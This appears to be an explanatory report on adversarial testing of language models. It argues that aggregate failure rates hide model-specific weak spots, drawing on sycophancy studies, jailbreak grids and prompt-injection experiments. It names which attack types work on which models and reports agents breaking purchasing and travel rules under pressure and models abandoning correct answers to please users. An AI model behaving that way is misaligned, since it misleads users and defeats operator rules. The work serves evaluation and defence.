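# Model-specific vulnerability profiles in adversarial testing, and robustness to several kinds of attack at once

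## What is a vulnerability profile, and why can an average hide it?

Adversarial testing means giving an AI model inputs designed to make it fail and counting how often it does. For language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, the result is usually a single aggregate failure rate, which is the share of all adversarial trials in which the model fails. A vulnerability profile lists the model's failure rate separately for each attack type. Attack types are categories of adversarial input, grouped by how they try to make the model fail. For example, one type claims that most people disagree with the model, and another appeals to emotion.

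Testers traditionally looked for examples of what could go wrong. They now increasingly publish attack success rates and use them to claim that one system is safer than another, according to *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026). Such a ranking can mislead even when every count behind it is correct, because two models with the same average may fail under quite different attacks.

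### The parts of an adversarial test

A test needs a model, a task with a known correct behaviour, an added pressure, and a judge that scores the outcome. The judge may be a person, a program that searches for certain phrases, or another language model. What counts as failure depends on the task, and most tests fall into one of three groups.

Some tests measure whether a model keeps a correct answer under social pressure, which is an attempt to change its answer through authority, consensus, emotion, insistence or similar means, without new evidence. In *Consistency of Large Reasoning Models Under Multi-Turn Attacks*, Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026) gave nine models a set of 700 multiple-choice questions. Whenever a model answered correctly, they sent it eight follow-up messages in random order, each using a different type of attack, such as claiming that most people disagreed. None of the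 messages contained evidence, so the model should have kept its answer. The flip rate is the share of initially correct answers that a model abandons under this pressure.

Other tests try to make a model comply with a harmful request that it would otherwise refuse. A prompt built to do this is called a jailbreak. For example, if a model declines to help with a phishing website, the tester might disguise the request by translating it into a language that few people speak. *AILuminate Security* (Goel, Parrish and colleagues, 2025) treats jailbreaking as a special case of prompt injection, the wider family of attacks that work through the text a model reads, whether or not the user wrote it. For jailbreaks, testers report an attack success rate, which is the share of attempts that produce the behaviour the attack aims at.

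The remaining group tests whether agents, models that carry out tasks on someone's behalf, break rules under pressure. Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026), in *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, set up twelve models as a company's purchasing bot and asked each to choose a supplier of toner cartridges. The bot's instructions included an environmental regulation covering purchases over $1,000. Only two of the five suppliers held the relevant certificate, and the cheaper of those charged $5,200, compared with $2,800 for the cheapest supplier without one. In some trials the employee making the request also cited a deadline. A bot failed if it picked an uncertified supplier. *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure* (2026) creates the same conflict with a travel booking in which company policy forbids flights but only a flight can meet the user's deadline. Some of its tasks have no permitted solution,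 so the right behaviour is to decline the job.

The right behaviour is clearer in some tests than in others. A multiple-choice question has an answer key, and a supplier either holds a certificate or does not. It is harder to decide which requests are harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues compared the ten "political activities" prompts in a published set of supposedly harmful requests with OpenAI's usage policy. They judged that complying would clearly violate the policy for one prompt, was borderline for seven, and was plainly permitted for two. A model that answers the two permitted prompts is still recorded as unsafe.

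The method used to judge whether an attack succeeded matters as much as the prompts. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) tested eight attack types with 50 harmful requests on each of three models, and scored the results in several ways. Translation into low-resource languages (those with little text to train on) succeeded in 144 of 150 cases according to a keyword check, 94 according to a fine-tuned scoring model, and 4 according to another scorer. It was the strongest of the eight attack types under the first two scorers and the weakest under the third. Inspection of 50 responses from one model, Vicuna, helped explain the difference, because 31 only translated the request back into English and so contained neither a refusal phrase nor any help.

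A judge can also distort a comparison between models. If a model fails in a share *t* of trials, and the judge catches a share *c* of the real failures and wrongly flags a share *f* of the safe responses, the failure rate it reports will on average be *ct* + *f*(1 − *t*). Chouldechova and colleagues work through an example in which two systems both fail half the time and the judge is right on 80% of the outputs of each. The judge still reports failure rates of 46% for one system and 60% for the other, because it makes different mistakes on each. Their figures imply that it catches 76% of real failures and wrongly flags 16% of safe responses on the first system, compared with 90% and 30% on the second.

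### The table of failure rates

The failure rate *r*(*m*, *a*) is the fraction of model *m*'s trials with attack type *a* in which the model failed. These rates form a table with one row for each model and one column for each attack type. A model's row is its vulnerability profile.

To make the columns comparable, only the pressure should change. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) is a clear example. It has 40 scenarios, each a concrete test situation with a task, setting, rule and pressure, and each scenario has two versions. The user orders a particular result in one version and offers an incentive for it in the other, while the files, tools and rules stay the same. Successes should also be counted the same way. Chouldechova and colleagues criticise an earlier comparison that allowed one jailbreak method a single response per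 request and its rival 392. An attack with a 1% chance of success on each try succeeds at least once in 392 tries about 98% of the time.

The aggregate failure rate is a weighted mean of the row:

*R*(*m*) = *w*₁*r*(*m*, *a*₁) + *w*₂*r*(*m*, *a*₂) + … + *w*ₖ*r*(*m*, *a*ₖ)

The weights *w* add up to 1, and each is the share of trials that used that attack type. Whoever composed the test set these weights, often without realizing it. If a team happened to write twice as many prompts for one attack type as for another, that type gets twice the weight.

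An average also depends on which hazards the prompts cover. MLCommons, an industry consortium that publishes benchmarks, summarizes its jailbreak test in one figure, the "Resilience Gap", which is the share of safe responses under normal conditions minus the share under attack. In its illustration, a model that is safe 80% of the time normally and 60% under attack has a gap of 20 percentage points. The prompts come from a larger set balanced across hazards such as violent crime, privacy harms and hate. Even balance is a sensible default, but real attackers may not spread their efforts evenly, and a different mix would give a different gap. Goel and colleagues also report the gap for each hazard, so readers can apply other weights.

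This invented example shows how much an average can hide. Testers run 100 trials of each of four attack types on two models. The entries are failure rates in per cent.

| | Insistence | Authority | Consensus | Emotion | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 2 | 4 | 30 | 4 | 10 |
| Model B | 12 | 18 | 4 | 6 | 10 |

Each model fails in 40 of its 400 trials, so their aggregate failure rates are the same. A tester who had used only consensus pressure would have accurately measured failure rates of 30% for A and 4% for B, and concluded that B was much safer. A tester who had used only claims of authority would have accurately measured 4% for A and 18% for B, and preferred A.

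The tie itself depends on the equal weights. If the testers double the number of consensus trials, A's aggregate rises to 14% and B's falls to 8.8%. If they double the authority trials instead, A comes out at 8.8% and B at 11.6%. Nothing about either model has changed. A company choosing between the two would do better to ask which pressures its own users are likely to apply, and for that it needs the rows. (Other summaries of a row exist, such as the rate under the single attack type that works best, and they can rank the models differently again.)

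Researchers criticized averages before the current wave of adversarial tests. Burnell, Schellaert and colleagues (2023) argued in *Rethink reporting of evaluation results in AI*, published in *Science*, that aggregate metrics limit what people can understand about AI systems. A more recent position paper, *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases*, attributes the failings of current evaluations in general to a misplaced focus on aggregate scores. It proposes publishing every response to every test item, and introduces an archive of 10 million responses to show that this is feasible. Anyone can compute a profile from such data, even if the original testers did not.

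### Level, strength and interaction

The claim that models have different vulnerabilities can mean any of three things, and evidence for one is easily mistaken for evidence for another.

They may mean that some models fail more than others across the board, which is plainly true. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, tested four leading models under identical conditions and estimated the cost of reliably jailbreaking each one into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. The highest estimate was more than a hundred times the lowest. Among the purchasing bots of Okamoto and colleagues, the worst model followed the rule in 43.5% of its choices and the best in 89.5%, averaged over different wordings of the rule and different penalties.

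Or they may mean that attack types differ in overall strength, for which there is also good evidence. When Okamoto and colleagues combined a neutrally worded, weakly enforced rule with an urgent deadline, each of the twelve models followed the rule in at most 9% of trials. *Beyond Goodhart's Law* (2026) put agents under four kinds of pressure and found that claims of executive permission were the most effective, reducing compliance by nearly 49% on average. But claims of authority don't work equally well in every setting. In Li and colleagues' question-answering test, a user's claim to be an expert had the least effect of the eight attack types on most models. This may be because an executive can plausibly waive a company's procedures, but a user's expertise doesn't change the correct answer to a chemistry question.

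Models can differ greatly in overall vulnerability, and attacks in strength, without any model having a weakness of its own. Suppose two more invented models, C and D, face the same four attack types. C fails 2, 4, 6 and 8% of the time, and D fails 4, 8, 12 and 16%. D is twice as vulnerable as C, and the last attack type is four times as strong as the first, but the order of the attack types is the same for both models. Anyone who knew D's average and the general strength of each attack could have predicted its four failure rates.

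The remaining claim is that the ranking of attack types differs between models, and this alone makes a profile model-specific. Statisticians call it an interaction: the effect of one factor, here the attack type, depends on another, here the model. A simple way to measure it is to ask how far each cell of the table departs from what level and strength would predict:

interaction(*m*, *a*) = *r*(*m*, *a*) − mean of row *m* − mean of column *a* + overall mean

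In the table for A and B, the column mean for consensus pressure is 17%. Both row means and the overall mean are 10%, so the prediction from level and strength is 17% for each model. A is 13 points above that prediction and B is 13 points below it. Because the two models have the same level, every difference between their rows is interaction.

The formula also gives nonzero figures for C and D, because the gap between them grows from 2 percentage points to 8, even though D's rate is always exactly double C's. That interaction disappears when the rates are compared as ratios. A change in ranking is stronger evidence of an interaction, because it remains under any rescaling that keeps larger rates larger. For example, consensus is the most effective attack type against A and the least effective against B.

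Real models can differ in this way. Sakib, Haque and colleagues (2026), in *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks*, planted the same malicious instruction in one of two places an agent reads: the output of a software tool or the description of that tool. Gemini-3-Flash followed the instruction in 8.8% of cases when it was in the output and in 74.6% when it was in the description. For GPT-4.1, the figures were 54.9% and 6.8%. Among the 78 possible pairs of the 13 models, moving the instruction reversed which model followed it more often in 35 pairs. Yet averaged over all the models, the rates for the two places were similar, at 37.5% and 31.5%.

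To check that this was more than a general difference between the two places, Sakib and colleagues fitted two statistical models to all 6,830 attempts. One let the effect of location vary between the tested models, and the other did not. The first fitted far better (a likelihood-ratio statistic of 1036.4 with 12 degrees of freedom, where about 21 would be significant at the 5% level). Testing tool outputs alone understated the higher of a tested model's two rates by 9.1 points on average, but two models accounted for much of that average, and the median understatement was only 1.4 points.

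Interaction can also be milder, with models differing under one type of attack but behaving similarly under another. In *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026), three Anthropic models differed clearly under attacks that relied on persuasion but behaved similarly under adaptive search, in which the attacker keeps revising the attempt.

A single table may show level, strength and interaction at once. Li and colleagues, who use the term "vulnerability profiles" for their own results, found that suggesting a specific wrong answer produced the highest or second-highest flip rate on every model they tested, which is a difference in strength. The effect of social pressure, such as a claimed consensus, varied from model to model, which suggests interaction. The following sections cover whether such differences in ranking are common, whether they survive sampling error, and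 what they imply for tests and defences.

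## Do models with similar failure rates give way to different kinds of social pressure?

Some do. The clearest case is in Li and colleagues' question-answering test, where Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI's Grok-4.1 abandoned correct answers about equally often, but largely after different messages. Other models in the test also had similar failure rates, but with no detectable difference in which kinds of messages swayed them. In a later experiment with newer models, the style of pressure hardly mattered.

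### Two reasoning models with similar totals

Li and colleagues took their 700 four-option questions from three published sets, which cover academic subjects, common sense and popular misconceptions. The nine models were reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. They got between 82% and 95% of the questions right at first.

Two of the eight follow-ups questioned the answer: one asked whether the model was sure, and the other disagreed and told it to think again. Two used emotion, one by expressing hurt and the other by being rude. Three used social pressure: a claim of expertise, a claim that most people disagreed, and a message that pretended to agree with the model while naming a wrong option. The last openly proposed a wrong option.

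Li and colleagues assigned each flip a cause based on the type of message that set it off. A flip after simple questioning counts as self-doubt, and the other three causes are social conformity, suggestion and emotion. They also looked for typical phrases in the models' reasoning, such as apologies or references to what most people think. The labels still describe what came before a flip better than they describe what happened inside the model.

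Each question counts once, however often the model changed its answer, so the four causes add up to the number of questions on which a model flipped. A fifth category, reasoning fatigue, covers answers that kept changing or gave way near the end, and it counts some of the same flips again. Li and colleagues include it when they attribute half of all failures to self-doubt and social conformity. Without the double counting, those two causes account for 675 of 1,108 flips, or 61%.

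Gemini 2.5 Pro flipped on 103 of the 640 questions it had first answered correctly (16%), and Grok-4.1 on 92 of 647 (14%). Their average accuracy over the eight follow-ups was also close, at 96.5% and 97.1%. The table shows what triggered flips in these two models and in the two least stable ones. The figures in brackets are flips per message, because the categories contain different numbers of messages.

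| Model | All flips | Self-doubt (2 messages) | Social conformity (3 messages) | Suggestion (1 message) | Emotion (2 messages) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 103 | 33 (16.5) | 31 (10.3) | 12 (12.0) | 27 (13.5) |
| Grok-4.1 | 92 | 8 (4.0) | 29 (9.7) | 44 (44.0) | 11 (5.5) |
| Claude 4.5 | 347 | 109 (54.5) | 121 (40.3) | 41 (41.0) | 76 (38.0) |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 260 | 63 (31.5) | 86 (28.7) | 28 (28.0) | 83 (41.5) |

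Chance is unlikely to explain the difference between the first two rows. If Gemini and Grok-4.1 had the same underlying profile, about 30 of Gemini's flips and 26 of Grok-4.1's would be expected to follow the suggested answer, but the actual counts were 12 and 44. A chi-squared test, which measures how far the actual counts are from the expected ones, gives a value of about 40 with 3 degrees of freedom. Chance alone would produce a value above 7.8 one time in twenty, and a value of 40 or more less than one time in ten million. The test treats flips as independent, which is not quite right, since both models faced the same questions and some questions probably produce flips more easily than others. But the value is high enough that chance would remain unlikely even after a sizeable correction for this and for the fact that nine models can be paired in 36 ways.

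The profiles look different when flips are divided by the number of messages. Suggestion is the smallest of Gemini's four counts, but it comes from a single message, and its 12 flips are close to Gemini's average of 13 per message. Gemini has no pronounced weak spot by this measure. Grok-4.1 is weakest against suggestion, where the suggested answer caused more than four times as many flips as the average message in any other category. The true contrast may be larger, because the message that pretends to agree also names a wrong option, but its flips count as social conformity.

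Counting flips per message also changes the result for the other two models. By raw count, social conformity caused the most flips in both Claude 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1. Per message, Claude 4.5 flipped most often after simple questioning, and DeepSeek-R1 after emotional messages.

The order of the messages is a bigger problem than sampling error. Li and colleagues describe it as random, but the results suggest that Grok-4.1 received the suggested answer sixth on most or all of the questions behind these figures. Its accuracy fell from 98.3% after the fifth message to 91.5% after the sixth, a net loss of 44 correct answers, and it made exactly 44 flips after the suggested answer. If each question had its own random order, those flips would have been spread over all eight rounds. The match may be a coincidence. If it is not, and Gemini received the suggestion at a different point, some of the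 difference between the two models comes from timing.

### Is a suggested wrong answer strong against every model?

Li and colleagues report that the suggested answer ranked first or second on every model, but their counts for OpenAI's GPT-5.1 seem to contradict this. GPT-5.1 flipped 3 times after the suggestion, 18 times after the two questioning messages and 8 times after the two emotional ones. At least one questioning message therefore caused 9 or more flips, and at least one emotional message caused 4 or more, so the suggestion ranks third at best. If the reported ranking did hold for every model, Grok-4.1 would have an extreme version of a weakness that all nine models share.

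By the same arithmetic, the suggested answer ranks third or lower for six of the nine models and can rank first or second only for Claude 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Grok-4.1. The claim rests on a chart of flip rates, and repeated flips on the same question would explain the mismatch if the chart includes them, because the counts by cause leave them out. Until someone reconciles the chart with the counts, it is safer to treat the suggested answer as a particular weakness of Grok-4.1 than as an attack that works on every model.

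Most of the close pairs in this test have less distinct profiles. Gemini and Alibaba's Qwen-3 flipped 103 and 128 times, and their flips divide among the four causes in much the same way (chi-squared of 3.4, where 7.8 would be significant). The three most stable models, Grok-3, GPT-5.1 and GPT-OSS, flipped 39, 33 and 30 times, and their profiles don't differ significantly in a joint test either (chi-squared of 7.0 with 6 degrees of freedom, where 12.6 would be significant). Their profiles may still differ, because thirty flips divided among four causes are too few to reveal anything but a very large difference. Profiles are therefore hardest to measure for the models that flip least.

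### Right answers abandoned and wrong answers dropped

A test that begins only from correct answers leaves out what a model does when it was wrong to begin with. Pokharel and Agrawal (2026), in *Disentangling Robustness and Sycophancy in Multilingual LLMs*, measured both. Their subject is sycophancy, which means siding with the user at the expense of accuracy. A model that agrees with a mistaken user may have known better, or it may never have known the answer. They separate the two by asking each question once without pressure and once with it, and sorting the results into four cells:

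| | Keeps its answer under pressure | Changes its answer under pressure |
|---|---|---|
| **Right without pressure** | Robust | True sycophancy |
| **Wrong without pressure** | Honest uncertainty | Uninformed deference |

They tested three fairly small models: Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini. They took 100 questions each from TruthfulQA, which targets popular misconceptions, and Global-MMLU, a multilingual set of exam questions. They asked each question in six languages (English, Spanish, French, Russian, Chinese and Japanese) under four types of pressure, for a total of 2,400 trials per model on each dataset. None of the pressure messages proposed a particular wrong answer.

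The cell names are slightly stronger than the method supports. A single multiple-choice answer is weak evidence of knowledge, and a model that guessed correctly and then changed its answer would fall under "true sycophancy".

Pokharel and Agrawal argue that similar overall failure rates can hide different mixtures of failure, but their example is poor. They call Llama's rate of changed answers on TruthfulQA (64.6% of trials) similar to Qwen's on Global-MMLU (52.1%), although the rates are 12 points apart and come from different questions. Comparing the two models on TruthfulQA alone illustrates the point better. The entries are percentages of all trials.

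| TruthfulQA trials | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Right, kept | 24.5 | 40.8 |
| Right, changed | 23.4 | 22.9 |
| Wrong, kept | 11.0 | 9.5 |
| Wrong, changed | 41.2 | 26.9 |

Llama and Qwen abandoned a correct answer in almost the same share of trials, but Llama also dropped a wrong answer in 41% of trials, compared with 27% for Qwen. Llama would therefore seem much more easily swayed to a tester who counted every change of answer, but not to one who counted only the correct answers lost.

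Llama and Qwen tie when failures are counted as a share of all trials, but not when they are counted as a share of initially correct answers. Without pressure, Llama answered only 48% of the questions correctly and Qwen 64%, so Llama had fewer correct answers to lose. Llama abandoned 48.6% of its correct answers and Qwen 35.3%. This percentage, called the flip rate, is the fairest measure of how well a model holds on to what it got right. The share of all trials is closer to what a user would experience, since it also reflects how often the model is right to begin with.

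Dropping a wrong answer is not always a failure, either. In roughly 40–45% of these cases, with little difference between the three models, the model moved to the correct answer. Guessing would do about as well, since a model that rejects its first choice and picks at random from the rest will be right half the time with three options and a third of the time with four. The pressure seems to have made the models choose again without helping them find the right answer.

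### The weak spots of three small models

Pokharel and Agrawal also report the flip rate for each type of pressure. "Flat contradiction" here refers to the condition they call "authority", in which the user says the answer is wrong and asks the model to reconsider, without claiming any credentials. (Other tests use "authority" for a claim of expertise or rank.) "Doubt" refers to the condition they call a repeated challenge, although the user expresses doubt only once. The table gives the percentage of initially correct answers that each model abandoned, with the highest figure in each row in bold.

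| Model | Dataset | Flat contradiction | Peers disagree | Doubt | Emotion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | TruthfulQA | 56.1 | 40.8 | 38.7 | **59.9** |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Global-MMLU | 69.4 | 60.5 | 50.2 | **76.1** |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | TruthfulQA | 30.9 | **47.4** | 24.6 | 40.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Global-MMLU | 42.4 | 42.4 | 38.6 | **50.6** |
| GPT-5.4 mini | TruthfulQA | **38.7** | 17.1 | 13.4 | 16.5 |
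| GPT-5.4 mini | Global-MMLU | **47.6** | 14.3 | 14.1 | 17.6 |

GPT-5.4 mini has the most distinctive profile. On both datasets, flat contradiction made it abandon more than twice as many correct answers as any other pressure did. It is the most robust of the three models on average and flipped less than Qwen under each of the other pressures, but under flat contradiction it flipped more than Qwen on both datasets. Testing with flat contradiction alone would therefore have ranked the two models in the wrong order for every other pressure.

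To check the weak spots, Pokharel and Agrawal compared the most effective pressure in each row with the runner-up using McNemar's test, which takes only the cases where the two pressures had different outcomes and tests whether one succeeded in significantly more of them. The difference was significant in five of the six rows after correction for multiple comparisons. The exception was Llama on TruthfulQA, where emotion led flat contradiction by less than 4 points (p = 0.185). Peer pressure's lead for Qwen on TruthfulQA was barely significant (p = 0.048), and a different pressure led on the other dataset, so it would be risky to conclude that Qwen is especially vulnerable to peer pressure in general.

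Llama's apparent weakness to emotional pressure may partly be a tendency to comply with requests. The emotional message and the flat contradiction both asked the model to reconsider its answer, while the other two messages asked only whether it was sure. On both datasets, Llama flipped more often after either of the first two than after either of the others. By contrast, GPT-5.4 mini flipped far less often after the emotional message than after the flat contradiction.

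Language also affects how often a model gives way, at least for Qwen. On TruthfulQA, Qwen abandoned 64% of its correct answers in English and only 10% in Japanese, even though it answered most accurately in English. Across languages, Llama's rates on the same dataset ranged from 46% to 53%, and GPT-5.4 mini's from 16% to 26%. A test in English alone would therefore have made Qwen look less robust than Llama (64% against 51%), although Qwen was the more robust of the two across all six languages. Both this paper and that of Li and colleagues also test defences, which raises the separate question of whether protection against one pressure carries over to another.

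### Newer models under pressure to accept a particular answer

Basta, Haghighi and colleagues (2026), in *Correction or Manipulation?*, also break down their results by model and type of pressure, this time including OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna. To guard against lucky guesses, they asked each question four times without pressure and kept it only if the model gave the same answer every time. A simulated user then pressed for a specific alternative. The table shows the percentage of the time each model gave up a correct answer for the wrong one the user wanted. The last column is the plain average of the other four.

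| Model | Plain disagreement | Claimed expertise | Cited source | Repetition | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna Pro | 3 | 5 | 14 | 21 | 11 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 4 | 7 | 14 | 25 | 12 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 56 | 66 | 81 | 69 | 68 |
| Ministral 3 14B | 53 | 75 | 78 | 69 | 69 |
| Ministral 3 3B | 74 | 62 | 74 | 79 | 72 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 55 | 82 | 97 | 93 | 82 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 99 | 97 | 96 | 100 | 98 |

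The smallest and largest of Mistral's three Ministral models, which were released together, have similar average failure rates but respond differently to a claim of expertise. Claiming expertise was 22 percentage points more effective than plain disagreement against the 14B model, but 12 points less effective against the 3B model. The 95% confidence intervals for plain disagreement are well apart (47–58% for the 14B model and 70–79% for the 3B model), while those for claimed expertise overlap slightly. The models answered the same questions where possible, so the choice of questions is less likely to explain the difference.

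Most of the table shows a shared pattern, though. Plain disagreement was the weakest pressure against five of the seven models, and the 8B and 14B Ministral models have the same average and similar profiles. The four pressures have the same order of effectiveness against both versions of GPT-6 Luna. Llama gave way too often for its row to show a profile. The repetition results may not be directly comparable with the others, because the user had five turns to repeat the demand but only three to apply each of the other pressures.

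Basta and colleagues ran the same test on questions that the models had got wrong, with the user now pressing for the right answer. Under plain disagreement, GPT-6 Luna gave up 4% of its correct answers and 46% of its wrong ones, whereas Ministral 3B gave up 74% and 90%. The researchers summarize the gap with a measure from signal detection theory:

*d*′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

*H* is the share of wrong answers that the model corrects, *F* is the share of right answers that it abandons, and *z* converts each share into a position on the standard normal curve. A model that yields equally often in both cases scores 0. GPT-6 Luna scored 1.6 and Ministral 3B scored 0.6. DeepSeek and all three Ministral models scored lower with a cited source than with plain disagreement. With a citation, DeepSeek gave up right answers at least as readily as wrong ones. So a type of pressure can make a model yield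 more often and make it worse at telling when it should.

### Evidence that the type of pressure matters little

Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Sycophancy Score*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion about pressure. They tested eight recent models from eight developers, with reasoning switched off, on 200 items that ranged from simple facts and logic puzzles to contested policies and personal choices. After a neutral first question, the user pushed a particular answer three times. In one condition, the user only pushed. In the other twelve, the user added a sentence before the same push. Eight of these conditions used a fallacy, such as an appeal to authority or popularity, and four used emotion.

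Adding fallacies or emotional appeals did not make the models more likely to give in. Models adopted the user's answer in 15.0% of conversations with plain repetition, compared with 12.9% with fallacies and 13.2% with emotional appeals. Of the adoptions present at the end, 84% had first appeared immediately after the first push.

Yang and colleagues then fitted a statistical model that predicted adoption from the kind of question, the language model, the pressure and the interactions between them. They measured its fit with McFadden's R², which is 0 for a model that uses only the overall adoption rate and approaches 1 as prediction becomes perfect. The full model had an R² of 0.523. Removing the kind of question and its interactions lowered R² by 0.485, removing the language model lowered it by 0.139, and removing pressure lowered it by only 0.009. The last drop includes the effect of the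 interaction between pressure and language model, which is what a model-specific profile consists of.

This is serious counter-evidence, but it doesn't rule out the profiles found elsewhere. The statistical analysis grouped the 13 conditions into only three classes (plain, fallacy and emotion). Appeals to authority and popularity both counted as fallacies, so the analysis would largely miss it if one model yielded to authority and another to popularity. Pressure could also make little difference on many items. For example, the models adopted the user's answer on only 1.3% of simple facts, and no choice of wording can lower that figure much.

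Every push in this experiment also named the answer the user wanted, whereas most of the messages used by Li and colleagues, and all of those used by Pokharel and Agrawal, only cast doubt on the model's answer. Naming an alternative may account for most of the effect, leaving little for an appeal to authority or emotion to add. *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026), a test of models that handle images as well as text, supports this explanation. Simply stating the wrong answer was the most effective of five pressures on almost all the models, with an average success rate of 58%, compared with 45% for authority and 40% for social consensus. But in the test by Basta and colleagues, the user named an answer every time, and a citation or a claim of expertise still made a considerable difference for most of the models.

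In *Talked Out of the Truth*, whether authority or consensus was more effective also varied with the model and the length of the conversation. Two models yielded more to consensus than to authority, against the general trend. When the pressure continued over several turns, consensus became more effective than authority on average, and the difference was statistically significant in both settings. A profile measured with one message may therefore be wrong for a longer conversation.

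Yang and colleagues did find large differences between models, but these depended on the topic. On contested policies, Grok-4.3 endorsed the user's position in 0.4% of conversations and DeepSeek-V4-Flash in 51.4%. When the user insisted on an exact value for something nobody has measured, Claude Sonnet 5 never agreed, and Gemini 3 Flash agreed in 35.6% of conversations. On personal choices, endorsement rates ranged from 38.6% for Grok-4.3 to 99.5% for Gemini 3 Flash. Someone choosing a model for mental health support or political questions would learn more from these figures than from a comparison of pressure from authority with emotional pressure.

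## Does the same hold for harmful requests and for agents that act?

The same holds for harmful requests, and the contrasts between models are sharper than in Li and colleagues' question-answering test. Two models can fail equally often over a whole set of attacks while one fails twice as often as the other on a particular kind. But many attacks work on most models, so models also share many weaknesses. There is less evidence on agents. In one benchmark, the same pressure was the most effective against all six models compared, and the most recent test of leading models recorded only three rule violations in 202 runs.

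### Two Qwen models with the same total

Krishna, Rastogi and Galinkin (2025), in *Weakest Link in the Chain*, compared three reasoning models with three related models that answer directly, using 35 sets of prompts in seven categories. On average, attacks succeeded 42.5% of the time against the reasoning models and 45.5% of the time against the others, but two types of attack showed gaps of about 30 points in opposite directions. An automated attack that searches through many versions of a request succeeded in 63% of attempts on the reasoning models and 31% on the others. Requests for web code containing a malicious script succeeded in 4% of attempts on the reasoning models and 33% on the others.

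These figures average over three model families that behaved quite differently. The closest match is between two of Alibaba's Qwen models, Qwen2.5-Coder (38.8% overall) and the reasoning model QwQ (39.1%). The table gives their attack success rates in per cent.

| Category | Prompt sets | Qwen2.5-Coder | QwQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play | 17 | 26.1 | 31.3 |
| Overriding instructions | 6 | 68.1 | 54.1 |
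| Requests for malware | 4 | 88.6 | 61.7 |
| Malicious web code | 4 | 13.3 | 10.0 |
| Terminal control codes | 2 | 55.4 | 62.1 |
| Appended text | 1 | 0.0 | 42.3 |
| Automated search | 1 | 40.7 | 81.5 |

The success rates for automated search are all multiples of 1/27, which suggests 27 attempts per model. If so, the attack succeeded 22 times against QwQ and 11 times against Qwen2.5-Coder. If both models had the same underlying rate, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about one time in 200 (Fisher's exact test, p ≈ 0.005). The evidence is somewhat weaker than this p-value suggests, because the attempts included repeats of the same prompts.

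The tie between Qwen2.5-Coder and QwQ depends on the mix of prompts, since role-play supplied 17 of the 35 sets. If each category counted equally, Qwen2.5-Coder would average 41.7% and QwQ 49.0%. The order of the two larger groups would also reverse, with the direct models at 44.4% and the reasoning models at 45.1%.

These results don't establish that reasoning makes models vulnerable to automated search. DeepSeek's reasoning model was far more vulnerable to it than its direct counterpart (81.5% against 3.7%), but NVIDIA's reasoning version of Llama 3.3 was less vulnerable than Meta's original (25.9% against 48.1%). The paired models also differ in other ways. For example, Qwen2.5-Coder is a programming model, and NVIDIA's version of Llama is smaller than Meta's.

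The categories mix attack methods, such as role-play and automated search, with types of requested content, such as malware and malicious web code. QwQ may have produced less malware because it judged more of those requests harmful, which is different from resisting an attack method. All six models date from September 2024 to March 2025, so the results are weak evidence about any current product.

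### Thirty attacks on ten models

Fang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested a larger grid of 30 attacks on ten models in *Jailbreak Foundry*. They ran the attacks with a system they built to turn research papers on jailbreaks into working test code. Every model received the same set of harmful requests, and GPT-4o judged all the answers.

Some models were weak against all the attacks. The attacks succeeded 78.8% of the time on average against GPT-3.5 Turbo, 74.5% against GPT-4o and 71.4% against Qwen3-14B. Even the least effective attack on GPT-3.5 Turbo worked half the time. The average is a fair summary for a model like this, since no choice of attack would make it look safe.

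The average is much less informative for GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI. It had the lowest average attack success rate of the ten models, at 9.1%, and half the attacks never worked on it. But an attack that disguises the request succeeded 82% of the time, and one that presents it as part of a report succeeded 51% of the time. These two attacks account for almost half of the model's average, and the average over the other 28 is only 5%. The model's general robustness would do little to stop an attacker who knew which methods to use.

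GPT-5.1 had a similar pattern but a higher mean attack success rate, at 29.5%. Six attacks never worked, and three succeeded between 78% and 94% of the time. Its weak spots differed from those of GPT-OSS-120B, however. The attack that succeeded 94% of the time against GPT-5.1 never worked on GPT-OSS-120B.

The two models also responded differently to requests written in a formal format, such as code or a technical specification. These attacks succeeded 65.2% of the time against GPT-5.1, more than twice its overall average, but only 2.1% of the time against GPT-OSS-120B, less than a quarter of its average. This is an interaction between model and attack type, however it is measured. Fang and colleagues suggest that commercial assistants need to handle structured requests reliably, which makes them more vulnerable to this kind of attack. However, only three of the 30 attacks belong to this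 category.

Conclusions about families of attacks need similar caution, because one method can raise a family's average. Fang and colleagues report that attacks that try many variants and keep the best succeeded more often against GPT-5.1 (50.9%) than attacks that learn from the model's replies (26.8%). GPT-4 had the opposite pattern, at 45.0% and 71.5%. But the "many variants" family has only five attacks, and two of them are versions of a single method, which succeeded 94% and 90% of the time against GPT-5.1. The other three must average about 23.5%, slightly below the average for attacks that learn from replies. GPT-5.1 therefore appears to have a severe weakness to one method, with little sign of a weakness to the family as a whole.

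The choice of attacks may also favour newer models. For 29 of the 30 attacks, the published result that Fang and colleagues tried to reproduce came from GPT-4, GPT-4o or GPT-4.1. These attacks were therefore already known to work on older OpenAI models, which helps explain GPT-4o's high average. Researchers may not have adapted them to GPT-5.1, the most recent OpenAI model in the grid, which dates from 2025.

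### How much of the weakness do models share?

The same grid contains good evidence that models share weaknesses. Of the 30 attacks, 20 succeeded at least half the time against six or more of the ten models, and 13 succeeded at least 70% of the time against that many. An attack's success against other models would often predict its success against a new one reasonably well.

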